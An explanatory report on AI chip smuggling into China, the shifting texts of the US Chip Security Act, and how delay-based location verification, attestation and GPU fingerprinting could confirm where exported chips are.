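# Location checks on exported AI chips: from anti-smuggling rule to treaty verification

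## Why does it matter where an AI chip is?

Location verification is any method an outside party uses to confirm where an AI chip is, from an inspector's visit to a signal the chip sends automatically. An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The United States forbids selling the most powerful ones to China without a licence, but it has no reliable way to learn where a chip goes after it is lawfully exported to another country. Since 2025, members of Congress have tried to create one. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that their main bill, the Chip Security Act, is on its way into the annual defence bill. Some researchers think the same checks could later help states verify an international agreement on AI safety.

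### What the United States controls, and why

The controls date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces controls on dual-use exports, which have both civilian and military uses. It gave its reasons for the 2022 controls in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS argued that China was putting vast resources into modernising its armed forces, partly through a strategy of "military-civil fusion" that draws civilian technology into defence work, and that advanced computing would help that effort.

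US export law sorts goods into numbered categories. The two that matter most here are 3A090, which covers chips with computing performance above a set limit, and 4A090, which covers computers and related equipment that contain such chips. Exporters therefore cannot avoid the rule by shipping the chips inside servers. A year later BIS simplified 3A090 and identified nine more categories whose products fall under the same controls if they meet the limits, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls target specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100, not the standard GPUs in gaming computers, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

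US rules on which AI chip sales are allowed keep changing. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules for other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS cited the risk of diversion, which is the movement of a legally exported chip to a place or user that the export rules forbid. The same rule also addresses remote access, the use of a chip over a network by someone in another place, by covering data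 centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

For physical shipments, legality depends heavily on location. The same server of Nvidia B200 chips may be a lawful purchase for a data centre in Malaysia but contraband in Shenzhen.

BIS enforces export controls on a small budget. When the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the agency's budget was $191 million a year, of which about $55 million went to enforcing export controls. The think tank put the likely profits from just three reported smuggling deals at $140 million. The administration has since asked for $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, doubt that even this would be enough.

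### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs the B200 chip, a contract manufacturer makes it, and Nvidia sells it either directly to a large customer or to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. The server builder installs it in a server with other chips. Some servers go directly to the company that will run them, and others go to a distributor. The few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with the final customer. They sell through resellers, which are small firms all over the world. Often a reseller makes the final sale, to a company that has a data centre or claims to have one.

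Under the present rules, Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods. A seller must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable too, since US export law applies to the goods wherever they go. But to trace a chip through a foreign company, BIS would need the company's records and perhaps access to its premises, and it may get neither without the local government's help. The export filings that BIS already holds show how much an exporter has shipped to a customer over time, but not what is in the customer's building today.

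A smuggler needs only one weak link near the end of the supply chain. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000. CNAS collected press accounts of sellers who declared their shipments as tea or toys. It also considered a more ambitious method, in which smugglers could set up a real cloud company abroad, buy in bulk from a server builder or the chip designer, and send some of the chips to China.

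Buyers in China have little need to hide, because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States controls. CNAS found 132 listings for these chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Universities and research institutions also appear to acquire them directly, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data.

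### How many chips go astray

Every estimate of how many chips are smuggled into China is an extrapolation from the cases that reporters and prosecutors have found. CNAS estimated the 2024 total by simulation. It modelled small purchases through shell companies and large purchases through front cloud companies, gave each uncertain quantity, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order, a range of plausible values, and drew repeatedly from those ranges to produce a range of totals. The median was about 140,000 chips, and the plausible totals ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If the median is about right, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power for training AI that China acquired that year, though the range for that share runs from 1% to 40%.

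The most detailed estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. It counts chips in H100-equivalents because a newer chip does more work than an older one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways.

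For the export-side estimate, its researchers added up the chips in every public allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter is detected. The median result was 530,000. For the China-side estimate, they multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

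Epoch AI also compared its yearly figures with those from CNAS for 2024 and from ChinaTalk for 2025:

| Year | Estimate by | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
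| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates have similar medians, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation. ChinaTalk's analyst projected forward from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the alleged smuggling: the Super Micro prosecution and the allegations about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or may have some other explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

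Customs records provide a way to check estimates of smuggling without counting sellers or court cases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to an analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a country's port without counting as that country's exports. But a gap of more than $3 billion in this one product is hard to explain if the amount of smuggling was trivial. The most likely scale seems to be hundreds of thousands of chips over two years, though the evidence is too weak to support a single number with confidence.

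### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men tied to Super Micro Computer, a server maker in California. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, identified only as Company-1, order servers as though for its own use. Prosecutors say Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, from where they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The widely quoted figure of about $2.5 billion is the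 value of the servers Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not said how much of that reached China over the whole period, but they allege that at least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits. The defendants allegedly responded by arranging for a "friendly" auditor and producing false leases to suggest that Company-1 had room for all the machines it was buying, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). For an audit in August 2025, they allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already left for China.

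Some of them came out again that December, when the Commerce Department sent an officer to inspect the purchases. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for the visit by loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies and their boxes. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. If the account is accurate, it exposes a weakness in inspections that identify machines by serial-number stickers, because someone can move the stickers to other machines.

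Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. The charges against both men remain unproven. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

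Nvidia's public position has shifted over the same period. On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Transformer contrasted his remarks with press reports of large-scale smuggling. On 3 December 2026, he testified to the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing on the oversight of export controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He told the chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

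*Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Huang blamed the smuggling on a global supply chain with many tiers. According to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026), he denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything or broken the export rules. He also said that the company had found no proof against Megaspeed, which both Nvidia and the Justice Department are investigating. So Nvidia no longer disputes that diversion happens, but it is still unclear how much there is and who should have noticed it.

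### The same problem in a treaty

Under an agreement to limit AI development, not knowing where chips are would be a problem on a larger scale. Treaty verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Developers train the most powerful models on many thousands of chips at once, so to check whether a rival was honouring a limit, a state would have to know where large numbers of chips are and whether many had gone missing. Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to try out the necessary tools early, while also using them against smuggling. But an export control is one government's rule, meant to keep chips out of a rival's hands, whereas a treaty would have to cover chips the rival already owns, and the rival would have to consent to the checks. The questions are whether location checks can catch enough smuggling to be worth their costs and risks,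 and how much of such a system the United States and China could both accept for checking on each other.

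## What would the US bills require?

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden countries. The original bill, from May 2025, called for location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce a year and allows periodic audits of the data centre instead of a signal from the chip. House and Senate leaders have agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. As of 4 December 2026, the act was not law, and the negotiators had not released its final wording.

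### The bill as introduced in May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the bill (S. 1705) on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced a House version (H.R. 3447) a week later. Both are Republicans, but the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four Democrats among the seven co-sponsors. The two texts are nearly identical, but the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have Commerce work with the Secretary of Defense on a study of further measures. The House text, reproduced in an archive of AI laws as AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would leave that study to Commerce alone.

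The bill defines a covered chip as a chip, or a product containing one, that falls under export-control category 3A090 or 4A090. The definition also includes two related categories, 3A001.z and 4A003.z, for products that BIS lists under another heading but that meet the same limits. It extends to any successor category, so BIS could not remove chips from the bill's coverage simply by renumbering its list.

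Under the main requirement, Commerce has 180 days from enactment to require that every covered chip be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as when a Malaysian reseller sends a server on to Shenzhen. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. Both matter because most diversion happens after a lawful first sale.

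This wording also limits the bill to chips that are about to cross a border or change hands. A chip already running in a foreign data centre would need no mechanism until its owner sold or moved it, and a smuggler moving such a chip would be unlikely to fit one. The bill would therefore do little about the chips already in China, or about older chips elsewhere that smugglers have yet to buy.

Commerce could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act became law. This would protect chip designers from having to use technology that nobody has built, but the basic requirement would not tighten as better methods appeared.

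The bill also creates a duty to report. Anyone holding a licence or other authorisation to export covered chips would have to tell BIS promptly on obtaining "credible information" of any of the following:

- a chip is somewhere other than the location in the licence application;
- a chip has gone to a different user;
- someone has tampered with a chip or tried to, for example by faking its location.

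This duty would continue after a resale, when a seller's liability now mostly ends. But an exporter would have to report only what it learned, and a chip's failure to respond might not count as credible information.

Within a year, Commerce would have to study what to add to the basic requirement, including ways to prevent tampering, "workload verification methods" (checks on what kind of computation a chip is doing) and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions, which could mean slowing it down or disabling it. For each method, Commerce would have to examine the cost, the effect on the chip's performance and the risk of new security holes. It would also have to estimate what it would cost someone to defeat the method on a large scale. That estimate is useful because a trick that works on one chip may be too expensive to repeat on ten thousand. If Commerce found any of these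 mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them within two years of finishing the study.

The bill would also let Commerce check the ownership and location of exported chips itself. It would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a chip register, a record of each chip's identity, owner and authorised site. In the Senate text, the register would record each product's location and current end user. BIS has no similar register now.

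In return, the sponsors offered exporters the prospect of looser controls. They say in the opening section that they hope better detection of smuggling will make this possible, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Commerce's later reports to Congress would have to include any recommendations for relaxing the rules on chips that carry approved mechanisms.

### A signal from the chip or a visit to the building

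The original bill never defines location verification. It defines a chip security mechanism as any software, firmware (the basic software built into a device), hardware or physical security measure. That definition is so broad that the bill's supporters disagreed with the popular view that it is a tracking law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), an article by a Washington think tank that backs the bill, suggested that direct on-site inspections might satisfy it. That is hard to reconcile with the words "outfitted with", which fit software or a tracking device added to a server before shipping, but not an inspection carried out later.

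A House draft dated 15 July 2025 removed the doubt. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) marks its changes against the original ("ANS" stands for "amendment in the nature of a substitute", a replacement for the whole text). It changed "outfitted with" to "secured by" and gave examples of acceptable mechanisms. A revised list appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga drew up in June 2026 for the defence bill. It contains four options:

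- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic confirmation that every chip is accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- delay-based location verification, which limits where a chip can be by timing its signed reply to a landmark server, a trusted server at a known position;
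- any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern.

The options are alternatives. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also reads the March committee version as requiring only one of the mechanisms, which Commerce would choose. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, has said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but the committee's version does not require this. Commerce could comply by sending auditors to count servers, without collecting any signals from the chips.

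Company confirmation is allowed only if the American company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. A large American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia could probably meet this condition, but a local reseller that sells to strangers could not. The condition mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether a foreign company that Commerce trusted would also have to meet it.

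The original bill required the check to verify a chip's location, while the March and June texts require it to enable "reliable verification" of whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. The June amendment defines that as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. Suppose a company moves servers from an approved data centre in Malaysia to an unapproved one in Indonesia. The original bill would require a licence holder who learned of the move to tell BIS. Under the later texts, the mechanism would only have to show that the servers were not in China or another listed country. That is much easier to show and fits the bill's main purpose, but a check that did only this would miss the first leg of a journey that ends in China.

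Rehman objects mainly to the word "periodic". She concedes that it does not have to mean regular intervals, but it does not require random or short-notice visits either, and a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. Rehman says she has no legal background, but her point about the wording is sound, and the Super Micro case supports it because the conspirators allegedly had time to prepare dummy servers before each inspection.

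Once the dummies were in the warehouse, even an inspector who arrived without warning could have counted them as real unless he switched some on or checked their identities electronically. The bill allows Commerce to require both surprise inspections and better checks when it writes the rules, but does not oblige it to require either.

### Later deadlines and more discretion

The table compares the original bill with the March 2026 committee text, as Rehman quotes and describes it, and with the June amendment.

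| Provision | Introduced, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Proposed amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | As in March |
| Limits on the requirement | Techniques feasible at enactment | Techniques feasible at enactment, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Techniques feasible at enactment, as far as Commerce's own report recommends |
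| Reporting to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce's rule must require a report when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion | Commerce's rule may require such a report |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
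| Chip register | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" pushes Commerce to do as much as it can, but it also excuses Commerce and the companies it regulates from anything that proves impracticable. A company could challenge a demanding rule by arguing that what it requires is not practicable.

The June amendment replaces the phrase with looser wording. Commerce would first have to study the options and recommend mechanisms that would detect smuggling effectively, are technically feasible and cost-effective, and are good for American technological leadership. It would then have to require mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with" those recommendations. In practice, Commerce would decide how much it had to require. It could still write a strong rule, but if it preferred more chip sales, it could recommend little more than audits.

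The original reporting duty applied only when someone obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place. The March text requires a report whenever a mechanism "fails to confirm" that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. If a thousand servers stopped answering a landmark server, or an auditor could not find them, that would have to be reported to BIS even if nobody knew where they had gone. This rule is better for catching smugglers, because a smuggler is likely to disconnect the machines first. But the June amendment makes the reporting requirement optional, which removes much of the value of the checks, because a failed check that nobody has to report gives BIS no reason to open an investigation.

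Rehman also criticizes the longer deadlines. If the act became law at the end of December 2026, the original bill would have brought in the basic requirement by late June 2027, and the March text would do so by the end of December 2027. Under the March text, the study of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028. Commerce could then take two more years to require anything it found, so the stronger mechanisms might arrive only at the end of 2030, if at all. Under the original bill, the wait would have been at most three years, and Commerce would have had to require any mechanisms it judged appropriate.

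At the rate of Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, smugglers would move about 240,000 H100-equivalents into China during the extra six months. The delay would account for fewer of these, since no check would stop every shipment, and the estimate is very uncertain. Still, the number is large to weigh against the benefits of careful rule-making.

The June amendment would require Commerce to send Congress a report within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and issue a final rule within twelve months. The original bill's whole requirement was supposed to be in force after 180 days, a month before the report would be due. Commerce would have to consult chip designers and security experts, and work out how the rule could apply in countries whose data laws restrict what companies may send abroad. That is a lot for BIS to do in twelve months, and it would probably have missed a 180-day deadline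 or written a bad rule. The amendment's deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could act sooner. Rehman accepts that it is probably too late to change them and urges Americans to press Commerce to move faster.

She suspects that industry lobbying, mainly by the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened them. The association did oppose the bill in March 2026. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited both "industry feedback" and technical help from the administration. Neither remark proves who asked for which change, but the one-year deadline was already in the July 2025 draft, eight months before the committee voted.

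### Exemptions and waivers

The same draft dropped workload verification and ways to alter smuggled chips from the required study. Commerce could still study both under a general heading for other appropriate methods, but it would not have to. The loss is modest for export enforcement, since BIS mostly needs to know where a chip is, but more serious for anyone hoping the act would prompt early research for a treaty limiting what large groups of chips may be used for.

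The draft also added a list of measures that the act does not direct Commerce to require, and the June amendment keeps it with small changes. The list includes any mechanism that might hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch (which lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely) or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area). It also includes any location mechanism that would need physical changes to the hardware. The list does not forbid these measures, and Commerce keeps whatever powers it has under other export laws.

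The June amendment covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, and it excludes ordinary central processors and most chips for network switches. It also exempts companies that only manufacture chips to another firm's design. It does not apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler who bought servers from an American data centre would face a check only when the servers left the country, and only if he declared them honestly.

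Commerce may also vary the mechanism by region and by company. It could require automatic signals from chips in a country with a bad smuggling record, but accept written confirmation from a trusted American operator elsewhere. This makes sense because the risks differ greatly. But smugglers adapt, and the front cloud companies that CNAS described would try to look like trusted operators.

The amendment would also let Commerce waive any requirement after deciding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security interests, and that its existing powers cannot deal with rival foreign chips that the act does not cover. The concern is that foreign buyers might turn to chips without location checks. All three conditions must hold, and Commerce would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand. The July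 2025 draft required only seven days' notice, but it made Commerce first try a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

The June amendment is stronger than the original bill in one respect. If Commerce chose to keep a chip register, it could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips, whereas the original bill would let it demand information only from holders of export licences and other authorisations. The wider group would include the resellers and logistics firms among whom chips tend to disappear, although Commerce would still need a way to make foreign companies answer. Rehman argues that the register should be compulsory, both to help enforcement now and because a treaty could later use the records.

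### Tips from insiders and licences to run chips

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also included location verification. When the committee approved the bill, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said that it would advance the plan "by implementing location verification", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The plan states policy but imposes no legal duty on exporters. The Chip Security Act would impose one, but it would let the administration largely decide how demanding that duty was.

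A second bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would set up a whistleblower programme at BIS for people who know about chip smuggling. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in 2025, and the programme is modelled on the one that the Securities and Exchange Commission runs for financial crime. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, someone who gave an anonymous tip could receive between 10% and 30% of the fines that the government collected, with exceptions for known terrorists and criminals.

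Rewarding informants could work well alongside audits, because large smuggling schemes involve many people. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, that scheme relied on brokers, repackers and whoever supplied the dummy servers, and any one of them could have exposed it with a phone call. But the reward comes out of fines actually collected, so a tip about a large American company could make the informant rich, while a tip about a shell company that has already closed its bank account might earn nothing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed this bill too, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*, but it is not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to put in the defence package.

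Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a bill in the new year that goes further than the Act. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip's licence would be checked before the chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview, in which Foster also said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the Chip Security Act's measures were feasible.

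The Chip Security Act would help BIS discover that a chip had gone missing, but investigators would then have to find it or punish someone. Under Foster's plan, a chip would need a licence to operate, which could make a stolen chip useless to the thief and so reduce the incentive to steal it. But the chip, or the system around it, would have to block unlicensed users, which is the kind of restriction that the House drafts say Congress is not ordering. Foster has not yet introduced a text that settles details such as who would issue the licences, how often a chip would have to renew one, and what would happen to a hospital or a bank if a renewal failed.

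### Into the annual defence bill

Few bills on chip exports become law on their own, so the Chip Security Act's supporters have tried for more than a year to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for over half a century. Huizenga prepared the first such amendment in August 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). Neither the Chip Security Act nor the Gain AI Act, a similar measure, became law that year. Nvidia lobbied against the Gain AI Act with White House backing, as Faisal recounts.

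The Super Micro indictment of March 2026 gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week after prosecutors unsealed it, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended bill by 42 votes to 0, a count given in the Office of Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. Such agreement is rare for a technology bill. The changes described above probably helped, because they gave wary members and companies less to oppose.

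According to news reports in mid-July, the Senate was preparing to add three chip bills to its version of the NDAA: the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman who accused Washington of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text.

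Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls and where Cotton's bill had been pending since May 2025. On 3 December 2026, shortly before opening that day's hearing with Jensen Huang, he signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed, and that leaders expected to release the whole package within days.

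Both chambers would still have to pass that package and the president would have to sign it. Until the text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure whether it follows the March version, the weaker June amendment or a mixture. According to Faisal, Commerce would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the choice between a signal and an audit remains. If so, the act's effect on smuggling will depend largely on which checks Commerce picks and how well they work.

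## How can a chip's location be checked?

The June amendment would let Commerce choose between checks that run over a network and checks that people carry out at the data centre. The network check it names, delay-based location verification, works because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message within a few thousandths of a second, it must be fairly near the computer that sent it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how to apply this method to AI chips.

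### Timing a chip's reply

A single check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before, and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops its clock when the reply arrives, then tests the signature against the chip's public key, which the manufacturer has certified.
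4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot record one reply and replay it later from a computer near the server. The server does all the timing, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

The conversion in the last step uses this formula:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

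The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Processing time is how long the chip takes to sign the number. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that this is probably less than a millisecond. Even a delay this short matters, because a signal in fibre can travel 100 km and back in one millisecond. If the server subtracts too much processing time, the chip will look nearer than it is. The safest choice is to subtract nothing and accept a somewhat larger maximum distance.

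Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip 5 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km away by fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit is 750 km. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by perfectly straight fibre and more than 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum.

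The size of each circle depends on the signal speed assumed. Radio and laser links can carry a signal faster than fibre does, so only the speed of light in a vacuum gives a limit that nobody can beat. But using it makes every circle 50% wider, so it becomes harder to clear chips that are where they should be. After trying real network timings, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases. It preferred the fibre speed for ordinary use, with the vacuum speed in reserve if smugglers turned out to have faster links.

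### Proving which chip replied

A fast reply is evidence of a chip's location only if that chip sent it. A smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the challenges and send the real chip to China. Attestation is meant to prevent this. The chip proves its identity and software state with a signature that only its own key can produce. Recent AI chips already have the hardware to do this.

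The owner must therefore be unable to read the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner who could copy the key into another chip could keep that chip near the server and use the original anywhere.

Most GPUs cannot run the exchange over the internet by themselves, so the ordinary processor beside them has to pass the messages along. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (an anonymous technical outline, not the IAPS report of the same title) draws on interviews with seven professors. It stresses that this processor must only relay what the GPU has signed. If it could sign for the GPU, or reach the GPU's key from another building, the timing would show only where the processor was. Newer products that put the GPU and this processor close together make them harder to separate.

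In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) doubt that stored keys are safe enough. Nvidia's attestation is part of its Confidential Computing feature, which Nvidia did not design to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has physical possession of the chip. A well-equipped laboratory might extract the key with a focused ion beam, which can cut into a chip, or with a laser microscope.

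A proposed alternative identifies each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. When many parts of a GPU are told to add one to a shared counter at the same time, the order in which they do it differs from chip to chip. Before selling a chip, the maker would record its results for many starting numbers. A server could later send the chip one of those numbers and compare the result with the record. This method doesn't rely on a secret that someone could copy.

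Tee and Happel tested the idea on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips. They ran each chip ten times with each of two starting numbers, for 480 runs in all. From each set of ten, they used eight runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They identified the chip from a single run 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they identified every chip.

That is a good result for a small test, but a real system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips, some of them hotter or older than when the maker recorded them. A bigger problem is that an owner could hide a chip's distance by speeding up the calculation. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so making it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to reach a chip 2,900 km farther away and return. That is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise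 this risk and want other researchers to attack the method repeatedly before anyone relies on it. For now, the signed reply is much better suited to timing.

### Why a slow reply proves little

The check can show that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. A chip across the street may reply slowly because the network is busy, its data takes an indirect route, or its owner deliberately delays the reply. The server measures only the total delay, so it cannot separate the effect of distance from these other causes.

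IAPS gave an example using real network timings from Osaka. A signal took 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between data centres in Osaka and Tokyo, so a chip in the Tokyo data centre could be at most 933 km from Osaka. The true distance is about 400 km, but the limit is tight enough to rule out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka covers most of China but also all of Japan, so the reply could also have come from a chip that really was in Japan but had a very bad connection.

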